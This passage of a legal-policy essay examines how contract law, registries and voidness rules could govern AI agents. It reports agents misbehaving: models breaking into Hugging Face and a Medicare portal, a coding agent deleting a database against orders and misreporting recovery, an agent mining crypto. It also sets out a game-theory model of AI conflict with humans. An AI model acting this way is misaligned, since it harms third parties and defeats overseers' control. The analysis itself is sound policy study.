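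Finally, sellers may not check an agent's credential. South and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes depends on the other party to enforce the user's limits, which makes that party a critical point of failure. The firm may still have a good legal defence against a seller that ignored a credential, but it might have to go to court to use it. A simpler precaution is to have ordinary code, outside the agent's control, send orders only to sellers that have agreed to check.

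### When a platform refuses the agent

A valid credential proves what the user allows, but it doesn't oblige a seller to deal with the agent. *Amazon v. Perplexity* shows the difference in a dispute over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon.

The March 2026 injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in August because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could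 expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

The ruling didn't give users a right to bring their agents. In a footnote, the court states that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, says this raises the question of what claims Amazon could bring against the users themselves. He thinks people would face legal risks if they had to research every website's terms before visiting, but he also notes that Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents.

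On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that it now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

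Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details without seeing them.

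Amazon could therefore turn Muse away even if a shopper had given it a valid credential to spend $100 there. If Muse bought something anyway, the breach of Amazon's conditions probably wouldn't by itself void the purchase. Amazon might cancel the order or close the account, but the shopper couldn't get out of the purchase just because Amazon had banned the agent.

Blocking also gives developers a reason to hide their agents, because agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block. Amazon's motives may be partly commercial. Perplexity argues that Amazon is suing to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. South and colleagues suggest a less hostile arrangement, in which websites direct agents to a separate entrance to present their credentials. A platform could then admit agents that prove their authority and refuse the rest. Current law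 largely leaves that choice to the platform, though the draft bill from Senator Warner's office would require large platforms to admit users' agents.

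## Registration as a condition of legal effect

A platform can exclude an AI agent only from its own site. A legislature could create a public register of agents and bar unregistered ones from lawful commerce. Striking a misbehaving agent off the register would then stop law-abiding people anywhere in the country from trading with it or lending to it.

### Hadfield's off-switch

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of this kind. Its first purpose is to show people whom they can sue. A company that does business in a state must register an address and someone who accepts legal papers there, so a supplier with an unpaid bill doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants the law to require similar public, lasting and traceable identification for AI agents. Whether the user, the developer or eventually the agent itself is liable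 would be a separate decision.

The register works as an off-switch if the law also requires counterparties to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it. An agent can lose its registration if it breaks the rules or if its training doesn't meet them. Law-abiding sellers then refuse to deal with it, and it quickly loses its economic value.

Hadfield takes this method of enforcement from a scheme for registering the most advanced AI models, which she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Commercial buyers of AI models would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered, just as employers do if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Buyers might have to check every time their software called the model. This would spread enforcement across many businesses, and foreign developers would have to register to reach the market.

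Hadfield's proposal relies on duties and penalties, so it is a ban, though one aimed at the counterparty. Suppose the purchasing agent loses its registration at noon and orders $1,800 of memory modules from an approved seller at 12:30. A seller that ships without checking must pay a penalty, but nothing in the proposal cancels the order, and the firm still owes $1,800. Similarly, under immigration law, an American employer that hires someone without permission to work risks a fine but generally still owes wages for the work done.

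Registration also doesn't show whether a particular order is within the agent's authority. If a registered agent with a $2,000 limit orders $40,000 of servers, a seller who checks the register won't see a problem unless the register records that limit.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a milder scheme, which participants designed at a workshop in August. A registry would give each agent an identifier that the registry could trace to a responsible person, and a profile that could state the limits of the agent's authority. A counterparty could read the profile, check only that the identifier existed, or ignore both. The scheme is much easier to start because it needs no new legislation, but it can't work as an off-switch while counterparties are free to skip the check. A compulsory check might begin with the riskier activities that Hadfield and colleagues single out, such as opening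 bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesizing biological materials.

### The further step of voiding the contract

A legislature could add that any contract made through an unregistered agent is void. This has an advantage over a penalty, which deters sellers only if a regulator is likely to discover the sale. If a regulator discovers one unlawful sale in 100, the fine has to be $3.8 million to deter a seller as much as a certain loss of $38,000 would.

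The loss from voidness is far from certain, however, because voidness matters only when one side wants to get out of the contract. Most firms want what their agents buy, and a firm that is happy with its memory modules will pay for them even if the contract is void.

The party that wants to escape a contract may be the one that broke the registration rule. Suppose a firm never registered its agent, the agent orders $40,000 of servers, and their market price then falls to $36,000. If the contract is void, the firm can use its own failure to register to cancel the order and save $4,000 by buying at the new price. Hammersmith escaped its losing interest-rate swaps in a similar way, by arguing that it had never had the power to make them. A firm might even leave its agent unregistered on purpose, so that it could drop any deal that turned out badly.

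Withdrawing a registration should also affect only later orders. A single model may run the agents of thousands of firms, and if deregistering it undid their past purchases, it could lead to far more litigation than the swaps cases did.

### Taking away one side's right to sue

Licensing law often prevents only the party who broke the rules from enforcing a contract, so that they aren't rewarded for breaking them. In California, a builder without the required licence can't sue for payment, and the customer can recover money already paid. The customer can generally still sue the builder for bad work. In *Hydrotech Systems v Oasis Waterpark* (1991), the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim by an unlicensed company that had installed wave equipment, even though the company alleged that the park had lured it into the job with a false promise to pay.

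Under section 26 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm that carries on a regulated activity without authorization can't enforce the agreements it makes in doing so against its customers. The customer can reclaim any money paid and seek compensation. A court can still let the firm enforce the agreement if that would be just and equitable, which helps a firm that made an honest mistake.

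The rules for unregistered companies are milder. A company from another state that does business in Delaware without registering can't bring a lawsuit there until it registers. Its contracts remain valid in the meantime, the other parties can sue under them, and the company can defend itself if it is sued.

Such a rule for AI agents would bar a firm that used an unregistered agent from suing but would not affect the seller's rights.

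| Market price after the $40,000 order | Contract void for both sides | Only the firm loses the right to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to $36,000 | Firm can walk away and save $4,000 | Seller can still claim $40,000 |
| Rises to $44,000 | Seller can refuse to deliver | Seller can refuse to deliver |

The one-sided rule protects an innocent seller better because the firm can never use its own failure to register as an excuse. It also puts the loss on the party that could have registered the agent. But it doesn't protect a firm from its agent's overspending. If the unregistered agent orders $40,000 of servers, the firm can't use the rule to get out of the contract, and it can't sue if the servers don't arrive.

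It also weakens the off-switch, since a seller who is sure of its $40,000 has no reason to check the register. A seller who knew the agent was unregistered could even take the order and deliver only if the price moved in its favour. Combining the two approaches is probably best. Sellers would keep the right to sue unless they saw that the agent had lost its registration and shipped anyway. Those who could have checked but carelessly did not would pay Hadfield's penalty but could still enforce the contract.

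### Registers that owners might want to join

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registration system that relies more on rewards than on penalties. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration makes the agent a "legal-governance object", with defined attributes and legal protections that encourage owners to register voluntarily. Full registration also requires a surety bond, or guarantee of payment, held in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain). It requires a Ricardian contract as well, which both people and software can read, for settling disputes.

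Werbach treats limited liability as an incentive to register, and veil-piercing, in which a court makes the owners pay despite that limit, as a backstop against abuse. The register is also meant to give insurers the information they need, so that the scheme can sustain itself without a government mandate. A seller would care most about the bond. If the agent has posted $10,000 and the seller loses $7,000 on the servers, the bond covers the loss. If the seller has customized the servers and loses $38,000, it has to seek the remaining $28,000 from another source.

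*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, comes closer to making registration a condition of legal effect. It opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection, and the assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can determine which one approved the connection.

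The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a proposed legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Everything it does must carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. Without the certificate, the A-corp has, "as far as law is concerned, done nothing". The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other agents.

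If the purchasing agent worked for an A-corp and ordered the servers without the certificate, the seller would have no contract with the A-corp. The seller can protect itself, because its software can easily tell whether an order carries a valid certificate. If it does, the A-corp presumably owes $40,000, whatever its owner wanted, unless the permission itself included the $2,000 limit.

The certificate traces every act to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AI systems themselves responsive to the law. Agents need money and computing power to reach their goals, so those that control an A-corp's assets will share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Over time, each A-corp should become a stable entity that tries to keep its assets, so lawsuits can deter it. Kolt's doubt that financial incentives will change what software does applies directly to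 this prediction.

### The Delaware and Argentine bills

Delaware has drafted a law for a similar entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), but has not passed it. A joint resolution was only a first step, and the scheme still needs "actual legislation", according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state's General Assembly. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, had asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

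The Delaware House of Representatives' draft of 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with exemptions from some rules. Each AIC would have one owner and an AI agent as its manager, and a trial could last up to 24 months. AICs could test their services only with other organizations, because the definition of "counterparty" excludes individuals. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its registration number, its owner and the limits on the owner's liability. The draft doesn't require the other party to verify these disclosures.

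Delaware's Secretary of State would run the sandbox and could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved, for instance if the AIC acted outside its approved purpose. The owner could appeal to the committee that oversees the sandbox, but the draft rules out ordinary judicial review. Dissolution would shut down the AIC without voiding its contracts. The AIC would have to pay its debts, and its owner would have to perform any continuing duties or find someone else to perform them.

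The draft also contains a one-sided rule, under which an AIC that doesn't pay its $1,000 annual tax can't sue in Delaware until it pays, but its contracts remain valid and it can still defend itself.

The draft is less clear about a contract outside the AIC's purpose. Section 81-204 gives an AIC power to carry on activities "within the AIC's statement of purpose", and section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing the contents of its public filings, including that statement. An AIC set up to sell office furniture could therefore argue that it had no power to buy $40,000 of servers and that the seller should have known. That argument would revive both the *ultra vires* doctrine and constructive notice. Delaware's ordinary corporations can't avoid a contract that way, and it would be sensible to give AICs the same rule before anyone introduces the bill.

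Another provision addresses whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract, the problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it did. If an AIC's sales agent received a message showing the buyer's $2,000 limit but accepted a $40,000 order, the AIC would have trouble arguing that it didn't know the limit because no employee had read the message.

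Argentina's government sent Congress a much broader bill on 29 May 2026. It would replace the 1972 companies law and also permit automated companies, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The bill drew objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs when Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it before a Senate committee in June. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that it then stalled until August, when the governing party revived the debate.

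The committee was still hearing from company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs at a later hearing, according to the Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Around 20 August the government decided to amend its own bill after the criticism, and the main change affected automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house also covers automated companies, but its title refers to human responsibility (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*).

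### Whether owners could shed liability

The most common objection to these entities is that owners would use them to avoid paying for harm. Hadfield and colleagues warn that legal personhood could let people shift liability onto an agent, and add that existing law might hold someone accountable without it. Legal scholars have asked who would be responsible for an agent's bad behaviour in Delaware, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Spotlight Delaware reports that the liability shield is also what would attract companies to the sandbox.

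Suppose an AIC has $100,000 in assets and no debts, and its agent destroys a customer's data, causing a $500,000 loss. The customer can recover $100,000 from the AIC. If the owner had run the agent directly and a court had treated it as a tool, the customer could have claimed the whole $500,000 from the owner.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) reply in the Fortune article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that people will use autonomous software in business whatever the law says, and that a legal identity at least provides a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. They are not neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would run the sandbox and Nay founded the AI company Norm Ai.

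The draft bill shields the owner from claims that the AIC was merely the owner's tool or agent, but only if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. This means that it had enough capital for its business and that its assets exceeded its debts by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. The owner is also liable for using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or for letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its purpose.

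One provision might remove most of the shield. The owner "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the customer with the $500,000 loss could make the owner add capital until the AIC could pay. But under another section, owners aren't liable for an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters will have to choose between the two readings, which change the owner's liability in this example by $400,000.

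For contracts, limited liability could be a good substitute for voidness. An owner who puts $50,000 into an AIC normally can't lose more than that if its agent overspends, and the seller still has a valid contract. The seller needs to know only whether the AIC can pay, an ordinary credit question. The objection is much stronger for injured bystanders, such as the customer's neighbours, who never chose to deal with an AIC and couldn't ask about its capital first.

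### Could shutting AI systems out of contracts cause conflict?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, object to excluding AI systems from contract law for a different reason. They argue that the ability to make enforceable contracts would give advanced AI systems a reason to live peacefully with people, so withholding it could increase the risk of catastrophic conflict.

The argument concerns future AI systems that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist, and if it does, governments will probably help the company.

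Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. People attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000; AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0; AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

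If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 2,000 between them, although peace would have given them 6,000.

The result depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains control of resources the other side would have used, that striking first is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. The model also treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, such as one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma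 partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. Promising never to switch it off doesn't reliably help either, because people can't credibly commit to that as AI systems grow more powerful. A peace treaty isn't credible either, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue.

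Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals, and the AI might supply a cancer treatment in return. Both sides gain from each exchange, and an attack would end all future ones.

Extending the table shows how much trade is needed. If people are peaceful, the AI gains 2,000 by attacking, so it will prefer peace only if it expects future trade to be worth more than that. Suppose trade brings it 150 a year, with a 5% chance each year that trading ends for good. It can then expect 20 years of trade, worth 3,000, so peace is better. If the chance is 10%, it can expect only 1,500, so attacking is better. Trade also doesn't change the choice of an AI that is already convinced people will attack, since fighting back still gets it 1,000 instead of nothing.

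This suggests that the power to withdraw an AI's registration could help or hurt. If officials can withdraw it whenever they like, the AI can't count on many years of trade. If they can withdraw it only for breaking known rules, the AI has something that punishment can take away, unlike in the original game. Salib and Goldstein consider private rights a necessary foundation for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

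Their argument applies to a rule that AI systems may never make contracts or hold property on their own account. It gives little reason to enforce the $40,000 order, because the purchasing agent would not own the servers and would lose nothing if the order were voided.

Trade could still backfire by making AI systems richer, and Hadfield and colleagues worry about rogue agents accumulating wealth faster than regulators can follow. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity might need nothing from people. They expect AI systems to stop needing people later than many think, because people may keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI systems become better at all of it.

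Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak for their game to apply, because people can still reliably turn them off. That looks less certain after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction in 2026, although investigators traced them. For now, letting such agents hold money and make contracts of their own seems riskier than refusing, but a legislature that permanently ruled this out would give up a bargaining tool it might later need.

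## Harms that voiding a transaction cannot prevent

Voidness works only on acts that need somebody's recognition to take effect, such as purchases. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no such act. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so there was no transaction for a court to void.

### Break-ins and deleted data

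According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in July with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face cancelled those credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

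In this case, cancelling the credentials came closest to voiding a transaction. This prevented further use of them, but it couldn't take back what the models had already copied. A spending cap wouldn't have helped either, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers and used other people's online accounts, without permission, to store data or relay traffic.

An identity system might have helped investigators. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later. But an agent that is breaking in has no reason to present its credential. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes three similar incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, in which Anthropic's model compromised the systems of three organizations during testing.

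A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare portal and left a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal records or deleted anything.

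An identity check could easily have let this agent in, since the agent was working for a known company on a harmless research task. The check would have been more useful afterwards for identifying whom to contact, but only if somebody had noticed the breach. The agent broke in on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability five days later.

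The Australian government responded with measures used to enforce bans. The prime minister sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, which include considering mandatory reports of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Such offences usually punish a company that did too little to stop wrongdoing by those acting for it. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

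The best-known case of deleted data happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, and Lemkin got the records back.

| Incident | Voiding the act | Spending cap | Identity check |
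|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No effect, since there was no transaction | No effect, since the models bought nothing | Might have traced the agents sooner |
| Medicare portal | No effect | No effect | Might have admitted the agent; useful for tracing once somebody noticed |
| Lemkin's database | No effect; restoring the data was what helped | No effect | No effect, since this was the right agent working for its own user |

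Blocking works on physical acts as well as legal ones. If Lemkin's agent had been able to read the live database but not change it, the deletion would have failed, much as a capped credential stops a $40,000 payment. Replit similarly moved to separate the databases that agents experiment on from live ones. But blocking depends on the security of the system that does it, and OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face by finding flaws that nobody there knew about.

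### Harm within the agent's authority

The limits a user sets on an agent show what the user wanted, which may itself be harmful. A fraudster can sign a flawless mandate for an agent that defrauds people, and every sale the agent makes will be within the authority it was given.

Honest users can have the same problem. Suppose the firm authorizes its agent to sell old computers, and the agent gets a higher price by falsely telling buyers that the batteries are new. The agent had authority to sell, so a rule against out-of-scope acts doesn't apply. The buyers can still cancel, because a contract is generally voidable if one side was misled about something important. But if an old battery starts a fire in a buyer's flat, cancelling the sale doesn't repair the damage to that flat or the neighbour's.

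*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) gives a worse example, in which an AI agent runs a prison. To punish a disrespectful prisoner, the agent fabricates a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to withhold for a month a medicine he needs every day. He can't reach his lawyer in time, and his sight is permanently damaged. A court could later declare the order unlawful, but that would not restore his sight. Under the main American statute for such claims, he could have sued a human warden, but he can't sue the software because it isn't a "person". The state may also be immune from suit.

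O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could make any official act by an AI agent void unless someone had shown, before deployment, that the agent follows the law. In the prison example, this rule would help only if the pharmacist knew about it and refused the order. Voidness protects the prisoner mainly by giving someone else a reason to check, as it does for the firm with the servers. A pharmacist who received a convincing forged note might see no reason to check.

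### Counterparties who know

Making a deal void gives an honest seller a reason to refuse it, but gives much less reason to a seller who never expected to go to court. For example, courts won't enforce contracts for illegal drugs, but people still buy and sell drugs because dealers take payment before handing them over.

A company that rents out computers could treat a rogue AI agent the same way. Suppose it charges $500 in advance to host an agent that it knows has escaped its owner. If the contract is void, the company can't sue for the rent, but it already has the money. In theory somebody could reclaim the $500, but the escaped agent is unlikely to try.

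Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, suggests a stronger measure, making people who deal with an unregistered agent liable for what it does. An "untethered" agent is one that nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or institution. If the hosted agent does $50,000 of damage and the victim has a 5% chance of finding the host, the host expects to pay $2,500, five times the $500 it earned, so the deal is no longer worth making.

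Liability this broad would also deter honest businesses that can't tell whether a customer is a rogue agent. A host that checked and was deceived should probably not have to pay. Pearson concedes that some agents would still evade the rule by using stolen credentials, privately owned hardware or providers that don't comply. An agent could also pay a person to buy the hardware or open an account for it, and the seller would then see an ordinary human customer.

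Pearson also discusses a proposal by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan that resembles Hadfield's off-switch but borrows from maritime law, under which a ship without a nationality gets little protection. The proposal would be useful even if it didn't catch every rogue agent, because each provider that turns away unregistered agents makes operating outside the law more expensive.

### Transfers that nobody can reverse

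Suppose the firm's agent sends 40,000 digital dollars to a blockchain address whose owner is unknown. A court can't itself move the tokens in any payment of this kind, and in this case it also doesn't know whom to order to return them.

The firm's chances of recovering the money depend partly on the token. The company that issues USDC can freeze the tokens held at an address, so the firm has a chance if it acts before the recipient exchanges them for something else. Freezing stops the recipient from spending the tokens but doesn't return them to the firm. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it.

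This is one reason Hadfield and colleagues, drawing on their August 2026 workshop, consider heavily limiting AI agents' access to payment systems. They describe compliance checks before an agent could transact, limits on the kinds of transactions allowed, and procedures for freezing accounts known to belong to rogue agents. They argue that new payment protocols make agents' transactions easier to observe but don't address the accumulation of wealth. That seems right, since a cap of $2,000 per purchase limits spending but doesn't stop an agent from accumulating money it earns or steals.

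They also worry that strict limits could backfire by pushing agents towards cryptocurrency. An agent that can't open a bank account can still create a crypto wallet, which needs no proof of identity. It could earn money in the informal economy and keep it where regulators have little oversight and nobody can reverse a payment. The limits would then have pushed the most worrying agents to where voiding a transaction is least effective.

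How much this matters depends on why the agent wants to pay. A shopping agent that a bank turns away has no reason of its own to open a crypto wallet, although its user might open one for it. An agent trying to accumulate money has a strong reason to open one. Pearson is less worried about that agent than the workshop was, because wealth held outside the ordinary financial system is hard to spend. Agents need computing power, hardware and energy, which people sell for ordinary money through channels the law can reach. This argument is weaker where a host accepts cryptocurrency directly without vetting the customer.

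Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This takes little effort and would probably stop many accidents. But it is a poor defence against a rogue agent, because that agent's training has by definition already failed in some respect. Anyone with a downloadable model can also train the refusal out of it.

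### Whether agents have gathered money for themselves

There appears to be no public case of an AI agent building up and keeping money without permission. Hadfield and colleagues treat rogue agents that accumulate money on their own as a future risk. Pearson notes that AI agents can't legally hold assets today, though an agent with the key to a crypto wallet has practical control over its contents.

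Researchers working with the Chinese technology company Alibaba did report something close to it. An agent called ROME diverted some of the computing power meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The researchers didn't report that it had kept or spent any coins. Similarly, OpenAI's models used strangers' accounts during the Hugging Face intrusion to help with a task, and showed no sign of saving them for later.

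Agents have also spent plenty of money without permission, as with the eggs and the simulated bank transfers. Spending caps deal fairly well with mistaken spending, which is a different failure from hoarding money. The case for controlling hoarding rests more on what future agents might do, and on criminals who could tell an agent to gather money for them.

### Services already used

A firm can return servers it didn't want, but it can't return computing time it has already used. Suppose its agent rents $40,000 of cloud computing from an unapproved provider to run tests nobody requested, and uses all of it over a weekend before anyone notices. The tests save the firm $3,000 of work.

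If the contract is void, the provider can't claim the price, but it can claim restitution. Restitution requires a person who has received a benefit at another's expense to pay for it when keeping it for nothing would be unjust. A court then has to value the benefit. The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* recognizes several measures, which produce very different amounts in this example.

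| Measure of the benefit | Firm owes if it hasn't paid | Firm gets back if it paid $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price the agent agreed | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Market price, say $32,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Provider's cost, say $18,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 |
| Value to the firm | $3,000 | $37,000 |

The agreed price is the least suitable measure of what is owed, because using it would in effect enforce the void contract. A person who asked for a service usually has to pay its reasonable value, which here is probably the market price. An innocent person who received a service without asking for it usually owes the lowest of the possible amounts.

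So a court would have to decide whether the firm asked for the computing. If the agent was only the firm's tool, the firm arguably did, and it owes about $32,000. If the agent was more like an employee acting without authority, the firm did not, and it may owe only $3,000. The provider's claim is stronger if a manager saw the tests running and let them continue, and weaker if the provider had seen the firm's limit, because it then knowingly took a risk.

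English courts would start from the market price. In *Benedetti v Sawiris* (2013), the UK Supreme Court accepted that a recipient may sometimes show that a service was worth less to them than to other people. A firm that never wanted the tests would have a good chance of showing this.

At the market price, voiding the transaction saves the firm only a fifth of the bill, and the firm would probably spend more than that on lawyers. A firm whose agent buys services is therefore better protected by a spending cap on the provider's meter, which stops the computing when the money runs out.

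### Whether voidness changes what an agent does

Making an out-of-scope deal void takes away the gain from it. That could discourage an AI agent only if the agent wants the gain, knows the deal is void, and expects someone to undo it.

Most of the unauthorized purchases described so far don't fit this. OpenAI's Operator didn't profit from buying the eggs, and an agent that pays twice because it misread a message isn't considering contract law. A rule of voidness will directly affect such agents' behavior only if sellers start refusing their orders. Users and developers may respond sooner by changing the agents' settings or training.

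Now suppose an agent does plan around legal effect. Let *G* be what it gains from a deal, *q* the probability that somebody undoes the deal in time, and *k* the cost of trying. It expects to gain

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *k*.

If an AI agent would gain $1,000 from an unauthorized deal, each attempt costs it $1, and nine in ten such deals are voided, it expects to gain $99 per attempt, so it will try. Voiding a deal can take away the whole gain, but it can't make the agent lose more than the cost of the attempt, which is tiny for software. A penalty can make a failed attempt cost more. If the agent also loses $200 whenever a deal is voided, it expects to lose $81 per attempt.

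Fines work only if an agent has money, values it and can't easily abandon the identity that owes the fine. Pearson adds that a fine might teach an agent to treat bad behaviour as something it can buy. A sophisticated agent might also rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it.

A planning agent might also respond to voidness by hiding its lack of authority, for instance by inventing an approval. *Law-Following AI* would call such an agent an "AI henchman", one that serves its user loyally and obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. They would rather developers build agents that refuse to break important laws even when they could get away with it.

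O'Keefe and colleagues connect this to Hart's distinction between people who treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and people who merely predict what will happen if they break it. They think developers can make software behave as if it treated rules as standards, though they don't claim it can hold that attitude. They would not hard-code a short list of rules, because current models can already read and reason about ordinary statutes.

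Such training is meant to prevent incidents that voiding a transaction cannot. An agent that reliably refused to commit computer crimes would have left the Medicare portal alone when it couldn't get the data lawfully. It might still place the $40,000 order, since exceeding a private spending limit usually isn't a crime. To prevent that order, the firm needs the agent to follow its instructions, which O'Keefe and colleagues treat as a separate part of the design.

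The main objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this, and so would require developers or users to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before deploying it in high-stakes roles, especially in government. To be reliable, such a test must detect agents that behave well only because they are being watched. Voidness doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour, which is an advantage for the transactions it covers. The two approaches work best together, and O'Keefe and colleagues list nullification rules among the ways to enforce their proposal.

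### Damage that outlasts a void contract

Suppose the firm's agent exceeds its authority by hiring a company to move some files, then sends that company instructions that wipe a third company's records, causing $60,000 of damage. If the contract with the file-moving company is void, the firm doesn't owe the fee, but it may still owe the third company $60,000 for the damage.

The duty to pay the fee would have come from the contract, so it disappears with the contract, but the duty to avoid carelessly damaging other people's property comes from the general law, so it remains. A California State Assembly committee analysis cites the state's version of this duty, under which everyone is "bound, without contract, to abstain from injuring the person or property of another".

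Voiding a contract can even increase what the firm owes. Many service contracts cap each side's liability, perhaps at the amount of the fee. If the contract is void, the cap normally is too, so a firm that avoids a $5,000 bill could lose its protection against a much larger claim by the company it hired.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars the firm from defending a claim by arguing that the agent caused the harm on its own. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

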